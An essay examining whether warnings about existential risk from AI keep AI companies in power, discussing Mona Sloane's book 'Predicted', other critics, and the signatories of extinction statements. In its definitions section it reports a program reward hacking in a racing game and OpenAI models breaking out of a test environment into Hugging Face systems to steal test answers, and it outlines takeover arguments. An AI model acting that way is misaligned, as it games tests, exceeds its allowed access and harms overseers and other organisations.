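# Does the idea of existential risk from AI keep the people who build AI in power?

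## The dispute and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or other damage from which humanity never recovers. The heads of several companies that develop the most capable systems jointly and publicly warned of this risk in 2023, and they have continued to build AI since. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build AI beyond human ability within a decade.

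Critics ask who benefits from warnings about existential risk from AI. The sociologist Mona Sloane, author of *Predicted*, worries less about the rise of intelligent machines than about the use of prediction to organise society, which she says leaves little room for other futures. More broadly, critics suspect that if the danger always lies in the future and only the current developers seem able to manage it, everyone else has a reason to leave those developers in charge. People who study the danger reply that a warning may be true no matter who benefits from it. Both sides use a few technical terms, but not always in the same sense.

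### Existential risk, AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present meaning. His *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2012, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he had specified that this meant potential "for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord sorts the possible catastrophes by their permanent result, which could be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

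All of these definitions cover more than extinction. If a handful of people used AI to rule everyone else permanently, and little of value survived under them, the result would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Someone who warns of existential risk may therefore be warning about the people who build AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses a different definition. It includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems hold political control and still allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

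Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses "generally intelligent" for systems that "match or surpass human intelligence", which leaves open how to measure intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosopher David Chalmers that learning, reasoning and the use of language may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. They answer that a system of roughly human ability might already be dangerous enough, so the case for the risk doesn't need a precise scale.

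Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, or "in virtually all domains of interest", as Bostrom puts it in a passage quoted by Brookings. The usual account of how it might arrive is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become able to do AI research, each generation helps design the next, and the work speeds up as the systems improve. The computer scientist I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

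An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that misalignment may stay hidden until someone gives the system more freedom or capability. In a small, older example, developers rewarded a program for collecting points in a racing game, and it drove in circles to collect them and never finished the race. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a larger example, in which two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

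As Cappelen and colleagues put it, the basic argument for the risk has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People support the first by pointing to the recent pace of improvement and to the money and talent now going into further progress. They support the second by pointing to likely conflict. Resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI systems under control, so a powerful system with goals unlike ours would have reason to get us out of the way. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the three philosophers identify four main ways that could happen. The science may prove too hard, humanity may ban the research, the systems may have goals that leave us alone, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each of these faces an obstacle. A ban, for instance, would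 need the whole world to agree, even though every party would stand to gain by continuing the research.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident that one of the escapes will work, not that doom is certain. As they acknowledge, their argument depends partly on its framing, which puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. A sceptic may fairly ask why the two premises should get the benefit of the doubt.

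### Who gives the warnings

The "proponents" of existential risk, whom critics often treat as one party, lack even a standard argument, according to Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). When the three tried to answer people who had accused them of work that would destroy the world, they could find no single text that unites the AI safety community. The groups also differ in how closely they are involved with the technology, which matters more for the question of power.

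Some of the people who warn of existential risk from AI are independent researchers. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky has made the case for almost two decades, and the central claim of his 2025 book with Soares is that the big AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. In April 2022, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a co-founder of MIRI announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. It is hard to read that announcement as an attempt to attract investors. Yudkowsky and Soares have a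 good deal of influence over how others think, but they do not run an AI company, and acting on their book's argument would mean shutting down the AI companies' main project.

Academics form another group. Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor at Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal. They are the two most cited living computer scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio has since founded LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, as Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* notes. Such academics have prestige and the attention of politicians, but cannot decide what a company trains or sells.

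Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have the main say over which systems their companies build and when the public gets them. If the idea of existential risk "keeps its proponents in power", they are the proponents it keeps there. By their own account, they have less power than it might seem. In July 2026 Altman spoke of having discussed the "need" to slow AI, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. This explanation is convenient for the companies, since it excuses each of them from stopping. But Cappelen and colleagues, who are university philosophers and have no AI model to sell, give the same explanation for why a ban would be so hard.

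The companies also employ people to make their systems safe. Anca Dragan leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Saachi Jain is head of safety at OpenAI. They have the power of senior employees, who can advise, object, sign letters and leave. Staff outside the safety teams can do the same. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI firms of "gambling with our lives" (*Meet Jacob Coxon*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

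People also move between these groups. Dragan signed a warning in 2023 as a professor at Berkeley and another in 2026 as an executive at Google DeepMind. Dawn Song also signed in 2023 as a Berkeley professor, and in 2026 as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. A critic could take such careers as a sign that warning of catastrophe doesn't stop people from advancing in the industry, but two cases are too few to show that it helps them.

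### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by members of all these groups. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier another organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had asked AI companies to "pause giant AI experiments", but the new statement did not call for a pause. The organisers kept it short so that people who found the subject awkward could speak up, and so that worried experts would know how many others shared their concern.

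Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. No leader of Meta signed. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, according to the publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The signatories included people with no stake in an AI company, among them a US congressman, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia and several Chinese academics.

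The sentence committed nobody to anything. It set no date, specified no mechanism, and did not say who should mitigate the risk. A reader who saw three chief executives near the top of the list might well have assumed that they would do it, and critics have emphasized this ambiguity. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went further than the sentence, calling for guardrails and new institutions and saying that governments as well as the industry had to confront the risk.

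The signatories of that statement have since diverged. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a new statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Its 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. They said they feared that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results. The statement does not use the word "extinction", and Mowshowitz approves of the vagueness because it let people sign who disagree about how bad things could get. Soares, who disapproves of it, went through the text clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected most to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which he thinks presents AI as a good thing that needs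 a little extra care.

Only a minority of the companies' employees signed, according to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes. It puts the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, using LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. Many who did not sign may fully agree with the text, but with shares this small, the signatures can't establish what "the industry" believes.

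### Three claims that critics run together

People who distrust the warnings may mean that the risk is not real, that those who warn do not believe what they say, or that the warnings benefit AI builders whether or not they are true or sincere. Critics sometimes make all three claims together, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether the risk is real is a question about machines. In a July 2025 commentary, Brookings argued that AI companies were not very close to a system that could threaten humanity, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents nearing even a technician's level in AI research. That part of its case has weakened since. By June 2026, Nolan reports, Anthropic had published research indicating that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. But Brookings never denied the danger outright. It advised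 putting more urgent harms first, and it called developing generally intelligent systems "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on misalignment.

Some groups of proponents may be more sincere than others. An executive who warns of extinction and then orders a larger model invites suspicion, though fear of a less careful rival would lead to the same behaviour. A critic can set aside the question of sincerity, as the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders do in *AI Risks* (2023). They regard the predictions of people they call "doomsayers" as a distraction from present harms, but they grant that "these people are serious, and they mean the words they use", and go on to ask who gains.

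That last question is about laws, markets and money. Schneier and Sanders observed in 2023 that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were pressing for AI regulations that would be expensive to comply with, and so would probably protect large companies against start-ups. The example is weaker evidence about existential risk than it looks, because the two men invoked the dangers of criminals and terrorists, and Zuckerberg runs the one leading company whose heads had not signed the extinction statement. It does support the broader point that a company can profit from fear of its own product.

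None of the three claims proves or disproves another. A chief executive may sincerely describe a real danger and gain a commercial advantage by doing so. A sincere academic may be wrong and still help a company whose conduct he deplores. An organization can also have an interest in saying the risk is low. Brookings, for example, discloses that Meta is one of its donors, but that does not refute its commentary. The charge that the idea of existential risk keeps AI builders in power is a stronger version of the claim about benefit. A warning may bring a company a little publicity without making its position more secure. To keep AI builders in power, the warning has to make them less likely to lose the position they hold.

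## Mona Sloane's argument

Sloane's work suggests one way that warnings about AI could protect the position of the people who build it. People who believe that the future of AI is already fixed have little reason to debate it, so the companies now building AI would meet less resistance. This argument is reconstructed mainly from an excerpt from her book, an essay for her publisher and an interview with her university, all from 2026. She doesn't use the phrase "existential risk" in any of them. She writes about AGI and "robot overlords", and some of the steps connecting those subjects to the power of AI builders are inferences that she might not accept.

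### AI as social infrastructure

The University of California Press published Sloane's *Predicted: How AI Is Restructuring Social Life* in May 2026. Sloane, who teaches at the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in data science and media studies, had by then worked on technology for 15 years and on AI for almost ten. She told the university that she wrote the book because she saw the discussion of AI "wrapped up in doom or boom" and wanted a more sober analysis. She seems less bothered by either forecast than by their shared assumption that AI is something that happens to people. She wants readers to see it as something they can shape and should govern together.

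Sloane would instead treat AI as "social infrastructure", a system that people rely on without much thought and that affects how they deal with one another. In *'A dangerous proposition'*, the excerpt from the book, she describes how her email provider predicts which messages are spam and her bank enrols her in automated fraud detection whether or not she asks. She also chooses to use generative AI for chores such as making a spreadsheet template. All infrastructure makes some paths easier and closes off others, as a motorway speeds up long journeys but cuts a village in two. Sloane argues that AI does this to social relations, and that people rarely notice because the choices are hidden in chips, data centres and models, and in the institutions that use them.

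Sloane uses the term "prediction paradigm" for the use of prediction as a principle for organising society. In *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society* (2026), an essay for her publisher, she describes prediction as the design principle of every AI system, from older programs that follow written rules to today's chatbots and agents. She argues that when schools, hospitals and employers adopt these systems, they come to rank calculating probabilities above other forms of judgement. For example, an employer might sort applicants by predicted performance and never ask what kind of colleague the team wants.

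The word "prediction" needs a very broad meaning to cover all this. A fraud filter makes a prediction in the everyday sense when it estimates whether a payment is genuine. A chatbot predicts which word is likely to come next, but the spreadsheet template it produces that way is not a forecast about anyone's life. Sloane's worry is most convincing where an institution uses a forecast about a person to decide what that person may have.

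### Carnap, the oracles and linear time

Sloane traces the change through the logician Rudolf Carnap, who wrote in 1966 that "quantitative concepts are not given by nature" and arise when people apply numbers to the world. Numbers can easily be moved from one context to another, and they let scientists state laws from which anyone can derive predictions. Engineers who could predict how energy and materials behave were able to build aeroplanes, cars and telephones. As Sloane reads him, Carnap saw prediction only as a tool. She says AI has turned this view "on its head" by making prediction a logic for structuring social life. She calls this dangerous because it makes AI look necessary or even inevitable and diverts attention from the social forces behind it.

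Carnap's remark supports only part of this. It shows that measurement involves human choices, but predictions made with chosen measures can still be right. People invented the Celsius scale, for example, but water still freezes at zero degrees on it. Sloane's argument is stronger when people disagree about how to define the thing being measured. Nobody can predict who will be a "good employee" without first deciding what a good employee is, and a numerical score can hide that decision.

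In her best-known image, Sloane compares AI systems to the oracles of ancient Greece, where priestesses delivered prophecies. She says these systems are "melted into the infrastructure of everyday life", and that people think they are so powerful that their predictions rule over whole economies. She writes, "Where the oracle is, there is the center of the world." The comparison is about belief as much as accuracy, because an oracle has power as long as people act on its prophecies.

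The last part of Sloane's argument concerns time. An AI system learns from records of what many people did and predicts what one person will do next. Sloane argues that this "solidifies a linear time regime" in which the past always predicts the future. For example, if borrowers from one district have often failed to repay, a lender's system may turn down the next applicant from that district, who then never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in an endorsement printed by the University of California Press, praises Sloane for showing how such systems treat correlation as a sign of causation. Sloane concludes that the problem of AI lies in the importance people attach to this linear view of time.

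### From prediction to power in four steps

The criticism so far concerns predictions that AI systems make about people. It doesn't obviously apply to warnings of existential risk, which are predictions that people make about AI systems. Sloane links the two in her essay, where she describes the "biggest risk of AI" as a silent agreement that the world fits on a one-dimensional line, that nobody needs debate or pluralism, and that "our future (with AI) is already set in stone". Her criticism therefore also covers fixed beliefs about where AI is heading.

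1. The threat lies in a future that never arrives. Sloane says this of AGI, which she calls "allegedly inevitable, but always-in-the-future". She mentions "the threat of robot overlords" in her next sentence, so it takes only a small inference to extend the remark to existential risk.

2. People treat that future as single and settled. Sloane states this about the prediction paradigm in general, which she says carries the assumption that the future is knowable, linear, singular and not up for debate. Applying it to warnings of catastrophe is an inference.

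3. Those who claim to see that future gain authority over the present. This is an inference too, and a larger one. Sloane does describe oracles with great power, but her oracles are machines, and she does not say that executives or researchers gain authority by forecasting disaster.

4. Deliberation about other futures shrinks. Sloane states this outright, and it is the centre of her book.

To explain who stays in power, Sloane's argument also needs a conclusion she does not draw, that AI builders benefit when deliberation shrinks. This is plausible, because people who never discuss an alternative are unlikely to demand one. But the argument depends mostly on the claim about authority, which has the least support in her own words.

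The closest text on authority is the organisers' University of Virginia announcement of a panel about her book. The university's law school held the panel on 10 September 2026, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Mona Sloane joins U.Va. Law for a discussion of her book* (2026). The announcement credits Sloane with the view that AI's effects grow out of social practices, institutional logics and "professional authority", which AI then turns into technology. This describes authority that people already have and build into machines, whereas the argument about existential risk requires that people gain authority by making predictions.

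Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who published her own book on prophecy and AI, does make that claim. According to the summary of unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 657* (2026), she holds that people turn to prophecy to relieve anxiety and that this "grants power to predictors". She also compares AI to the oracle at Delphi, and she extends the comparison to people, which Sloane's excerpt does not. In a conversation published by Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, she is said to believe that tech executives are "the new prophets".

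Even with Véliz's help, the argument does not yet show that the idea of existential risk keeps AI builders in power. If forecasting disaster brought authority, much of it would go to Yudkowsky, Soares and Hinton, none of whom runs an AI company. The argument applies to Altman or Amodei only if builders can foresee more than anyone else, or if people think they can. This is partly true, since the companies know their systems from the inside, and when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI itself disclosed the purpose of the break-in. But that advantage comes from control over information, and it would remain if nobody had ever predicted a catastrophe.

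### Whether the warnings describe a settled future

The claim that people treat the future as single and settled does not fit *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger. In it, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. But they also say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, and they wrote the text to bring one about. They therefore describe at least two possible futures and a choice between them. They are also unsure about timing. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

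Sloane's description fits other statements better. The claim that AGI is coming whatever anyone does presents a single future, and both enthusiasts and people who fear AGI make it. The view that technology follows its own course is an old one, known as technological determinism. Sloane's description partly fits bare probabilities. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Such a number leaves room for survival, but on its own it gives a listener no idea what would raise or lower it, and it invites people to watch the odds rather than try to change them. This is close to what Sloane means by ranking the calculation of probabilities above other kinds of judgement.

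The effect on deliberation is also less certain than the image of the oracle suggests. Herodotus writes that when the Persians invaded Greece in 480 BC, the oracle at Delphi told the Athenians that a wooden wall would save them. The prophecy started a debate about what this meant, which Themistocles settled by persuading the Athenians that it meant their ships. Bensinger and colleagues likewise hope that their forecast will alert governments and voters whom the pace of AI has caught off guard.

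Sloane could answer that such a debate is too narrow. When people discuss whether superintelligence will kill everyone, they argue over how to build it safely, or whether to build it at all. They may never ask, as she wants them to, which futures with AI they would like and what "technology, science, and innovation are actually for". This is probably the best version of her claim about deliberation, because it requires only that one frightening possibility take up the time and attention that other questions need, not that anyone think the future is fixed. Researchers could measure this, for instance in parliamentary debates or news coverage.

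### The turn to data centres

Sloane thought the debate was already improving. In her essay, dated 3 September 2026, she wrote that the rapid construction of data centres across the United States had "at long last" changed how Americans talk about AI. They had moved on from robot overlords to electricity bills, noise and a possible fall in property values. "That is a good thing," she wrote, and she hoped that arguments over data centres would lead to deeper ones about the vision of society behind them.

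She presumably prefers this subject because people can act on it. A data centre has a known location and owner, and its neighbours can object before it is built, as some communities were doing, whereas AGI has no planning meeting for them to attend. The example also shows what she means by making infrastructure visible, since people who had never thought about where a chatbot runs were now asking who would pay for its electricity.

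The headlines soon returned to existential risk. Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days after the essay appeared, and Hubinger gave his estimate soon afterwards. Amodei then wrote in an essay, according to Franzen, that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. By 21 September Franzen was complaining that anyone who read the news would think AI was about to wipe out humanity. These events count against Sloane's hope that public worry had moved on. But they could also support her complaint, if a few statements from inside one company were enough to shift the discussion from electricity bills back to existential risk.

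Amodei's forecast fits awkwardly with Sloane's phrase "always-in-the-future", because it looks only twelve months ahead. Readers will be able to see by the autumn of 2027 whether anything of the kind has happened, although he said only that it "could", so he would not be proved wrong if it had not. Sloane's phrase does not establish whether dates like this tend to slip, but that can be checked against past forecasts.

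### What Sloane does not claim

Sloane writes that AI systems are "not just a hype or a deception" by global tech elites, as critics of the industry often charge. The word "just" leaves room for some of both. She argues that the systems express a wider change in how whole societies imagine and organise themselves, and that exposing a few liars would not undo this change.

She also calls it "a myopic diagnosis" to describe AI chiefly as heightened surveillance and capitalist extraction. She names no one who does this in the excerpt, but she may have in mind Shoshana Zuboff (*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*) and Kate Crawford (*Atlas of AI*). The sociologist Dixon (2025), in *working for ai*, cites Zuboff on the vast amount of personal data that AI requires and Crawford on AI as "an extractive industry". Sloane does not dispute such critics' facts, and in her essay she considers the "unparalleled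 accumulation of wealth" by a few individuals worthy of investigation. But she says that the spectacle of money and construction distracts people from the idea behind it, that prediction should organise society.

Many critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from corporate power. Sloane's position is unusual because she thinks a fixation on corporate wealth can also be a distraction. Anyone who cites her as saying that AI builders invented the danger to protect themselves has therefore misread her.

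She also does not argue against the danger itself. She disputes that AGI is inevitable, but so do many people who fear it, since they ask governments to prevent it. In the excerpt, the essay and the interview, she does not discuss whether a powerful AI system would have goals that conflict with human ones, or whether people could switch it off. Her argument is about the effects of believing in a certain future, and it would apply equally if the belief were true.

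Sloane's emphasis on society as a whole makes it harder to identify who could have decided otherwise, and explaining who stays in power requires identifying them. She told her university that "AI is only real because we make it so," and she includes herself in that "we" because she uses AI to look for academic papers, edit short texts and write up meeting notes. But a professor who tidies her notes with a chatbot and a chief executive who orders a larger model do not contribute equally.

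### Objections from Reid Blackman

Reid Blackman, who interviewed Sloane for his podcast *Ethical Machines* in June 2026, disagreed with her on two points. He questioned whether AI is really infrastructure and whether its predictions are fundamentally different from those people have always made (Blackman, 2026, *AI is Social Infrastructure*).

The objection about infrastructure has some force for the newest systems. Infrastructure is hard to do without, and few people could manage their email without a spam filter, but not everyone depends on generative AI that much yet. Sloane says that she sometimes gives up on it "with deep frustration" and does the task by hand, which is not an option when the electricity fails. Her description may come true as more institutions build their work around these tools, but it is partly a forecast, and she has particular reason to want that forecast kept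 open to debate.

Blackman's doubt about prediction is more serious. Insurers used tables of death rates to set prices long before computers existed, and bankers have always guessed who would repay. If AI only continues this, the AI companies can hardly owe their position to a prediction paradigm much older than they are. Sloane's excerpt suggests in reply that prediction used to be one tool among others and has become the principle by which institutions run. This is a difference of degree, but it can still matter, because it is harder for an applicant to argue with a score that every bank in the country buys from the same supplier than with a bank manager.

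### Whether the argument also counts against climate and pandemic forecasts

Climate scientists and epidemiologists also speak with authority about future disasters that most people cannot foresee for themselves, and they ask for changes in the present. The 2023 statement on extinction named pandemics as a risk comparable to AI. If Sloane's reasoning discredits warnings about AI simply because they are predictions that affect who holds power, it also discredits climate and epidemic forecasts, and few of her readers would accept that.

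Her account of Carnap offers a solution. She accepts prediction as a tool for understanding how physical things behave, which is how much of climate science uses it. Carbon dioxide traps heat whether or not anyone forecasts that it will. Human behaviour is different because people respond to forecasts. Véliz emphasises this, and argues that forecasts can fulfil or defeat themselves. If everyone expects a bank to fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails. If an epidemiologist predicts a terrible winter, people may stay at home, making the winter milder than predicted.

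This solution is only partial, because climate and pandemic forecasts also depend on human behaviour. Warming depends on how much fuel people burn, and the spread of an epidemic depends on how much they meet and travel. Forecasters in both fields therefore work out several futures. Climate scientists run their models for high and low emissions, and epidemiologists compare what happens with and without a vaccine or a lockdown. People can see where each choice leads and deliberate about it, so Sloane's objection to a single, settled future does not apply to these forecasts.

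Warnings about AI partly pass this test. Bensinger and colleagues say what their forecast depends on and what could change it, but they lack the physical laws and long records that support a climate model, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. That is a good reason to treat their confidence with caution, but it is not Sloane's objection. She objects to systems that assume the future will repeat the past. People who warn of extinction say the future will break with the past, and critics more often accuse them of ignoring the record than of relying on it too much. Her criticism applies better to forecasts of how soon AGI will arrive, where people do extend the recent pace of improvement into the future.

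The fields differ most clearly in who makes the forecasts. Climate scientists and epidemiologists do not usually sell the thing they warn about, but some of the most prominent people who warn about AI run the companies that are building it. If an oil company announced that its product might end civilisation, and then asked for a leading part in deciding how much oil to burn, the public would be right to check its motives even if its climate model were excellent. This suspicion is about the forecaster's interests, and it would be reasonable even without the prediction paradigm.

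## Other critics who say that fear of AI serves its makers

Sloane's argument would apply even if the people making predictions had nothing to gain from them, but most critics who share her suspicion start from what the predictors gain. They have made this case since at least 2023. That year, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) listed ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, from recruitment to favourable regulation. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave the critics a new occasion to make their case, and within about a week several publications ran attacks on talk of an AI apocalypse.

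The critics say fear of AI might help the companies in four ways. It could advertise their products, make them the experts governments consult, justify moving quickly, or distract people from the harm they already cause. The same article often makes several of these claims. But each depends on a different audience reacting in a different way, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Fear as advertising

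When an executive says that a product could wipe out humanity, listeners may conclude that it is extraordinarily powerful. That belief attracts investors, customers and engineers, and the company grows. Richard Seymour makes this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He holds that when people inside the industry warn of extinction, they mean that their work is "maximally important" and deserves unprecedented investment. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

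The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks the warnings also hide defects. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". If people think a chatbot is a precursor to superintelligence, the court cases it invents look like flaws in a promising early version rather than signs of a poor product.

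James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, applies the argument to share prices in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He says the story justifies "astronomical valuations" for companies that have not shown a steady path to profit, because ordinary measures of a business seem irrelevant if it is building "humanity's last invention". He thinks this explains why Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But he also mentions that Microsoft put OpenAI's models into many of its products, which would be reason enough to invest.

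Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of what they sell. This is an obvious objection to the claim that fear of AI serves its makers. One answer is that the same ability can make an AI system both dangerous and useful, whereas the danger of a cigarette does not make it a better product. For example, an AI system that can break into a company's network can also find the weaknesses that the company would pay to repair.

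In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, observe that extinction does not threaten anyone's current business model. The companies keep their profits unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter. A tobacco company that admitted to causing cancer could expect lawsuits from its customers, but nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. AI companies therefore risk little by warning of extinction, at least until a government acts on the warnings.

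If companies warned about AI mainly to advertise it, they would warn most when they had something to sell or money to raise. Companies with weaker products would warn as loudly as the market leaders, since they would gain most from seeming powerful. Meta does not fit this pattern well, because it competes with OpenAI and Google for the same engineers and investors, yet none of its leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement.

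The timing of the investment boom is also a problem for the argument. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, according to figures that Swoboda and colleagues quote from the 2024 AI Index. They find no evidence that warnings caused this growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the speed of what followed worried people. That is convincing for a period when anyone could try the product, although the warnings may still have contributed. According to a caption in Seymour's article, talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business". That is probably true, but a company can prosper in spite of its warnings.

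Bender's word "unsubstantiated" is also less apt than when she used it in May 2026, because in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. True warnings about AI's power can still advertise it, just as an accurate top speed can advertise a car, but critics who make this argument can no longer assume that the power is imaginary.

### The makers as the experts to consult

Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous, so journalists and ministers ask the people who built it, who seem to know it best. The builders then help decide which risks matter and what to do about them. O'Sullivan writes that the companies have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". Bristow and colleagues quote a blunter version of the message that critics think regulators receive, which is that they should be terrified and that "only we can help you".

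The science writer Philip Ball develops this argument from the Coxon affair in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He asks why the resignation of a 27-year-old junior researcher caused such alarm when Bostrom and others had been saying the same thing for years. He answers that reporters assumed that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best". He describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god," and did not ask where the number came from. Ball blames a myth of super-smart men, which the industry has cultivated, and a political culture with few means of questioning scientists. He calls the result "narrative capture".

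Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. This is too strong as a general rule. Employees have a financial interest and may absorb their colleagues' assumptions, but they have also seen tests and systems that outsiders have not. Alex Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American in 2023 that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4, because the company would not share or even describe the data behind them. In that case the company's authority came from secrecy, and the remedy would be to make it publish more, whether or not its employees are good judges of the future.

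Carissa Véliz, who holds that prophecy gives power to predictors, makes a more nuanced criticism. On the podcast Talkin' Politics & Religion Without Killin' Each Other, she says that predictions often pass for facts when they are "something like power plays in disguise". But according to the podcast's summary of her views, a prediction can also be an educated guess, wishful thinking, a warning or a veiled command. On this account, a warning is not automatically a bid for power. Listeners should be suspicious when a speaker presents the outcome as inevitable, which applies more to executives who call AGI inevitable than to researchers who ask governments to prevent it.

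If the argument about authority is right, we would expect reporters and officials to consult company employees more often than equally knowledgeable outsiders. The Coxon affair supports this, since his job seems to have won him a hearing that his arguments alone would not have. But he used that hearing to attack his employers, and Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak more freely, kept his authority because it belonged to him rather than to the company. Ball could reply that even a hostile former employee confirms that the product is astonishingly powerful, but that would repeat the advertising argument.

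Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings gave executives their prominence. Executives in many industries have dominated policy discussions because they already had money and position, and they usually did so while playing down the risks. To tell whether the warnings or existing money and position explain the prominence of AI executives, someone would have to compare how often governments consulted them before and after the warnings became prominent, or compare them with the heads of equally rich companies that don't issue warnings.

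### A reason for careful companies to hurry

Fear of AI can also justify building it faster. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, the argument goes, responsible people should hurry to build it first. O'Sullivan describes how each company points to a less careful rival, such as a Chinese laboratory, a competitor that gives its models away, or some unknown developer about to make a breakthrough. In O'Sullivan's words, "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." Every company can use this reasoning because each thinks of itself as the careful one, so they all speed up.

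In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, says leading companies often argue that not every developer can be trusted to build a safe AGI, so only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to try. The same firms keep most of this work secret, so outsiders cannot check the controls. Grba also finds it odd that warning about the dangers of AI improves anyone's reputation. He thinks that when engineers say their own product is dangerous, people should first question the engineers' professional ethics.

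If this argument is right, the companies most worried about safety will be among the fastest builders, and each attempt to found a more careful company will add another competitor. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this prediction. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that AI would benefit humanity, and it became one of the leaders in the race. Some of its executives then left to found Anthropic, which presented itself as the safer alternative, raised billions of dollars and joined the race. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, similarly argued that stories of doom encourage governments to compete.

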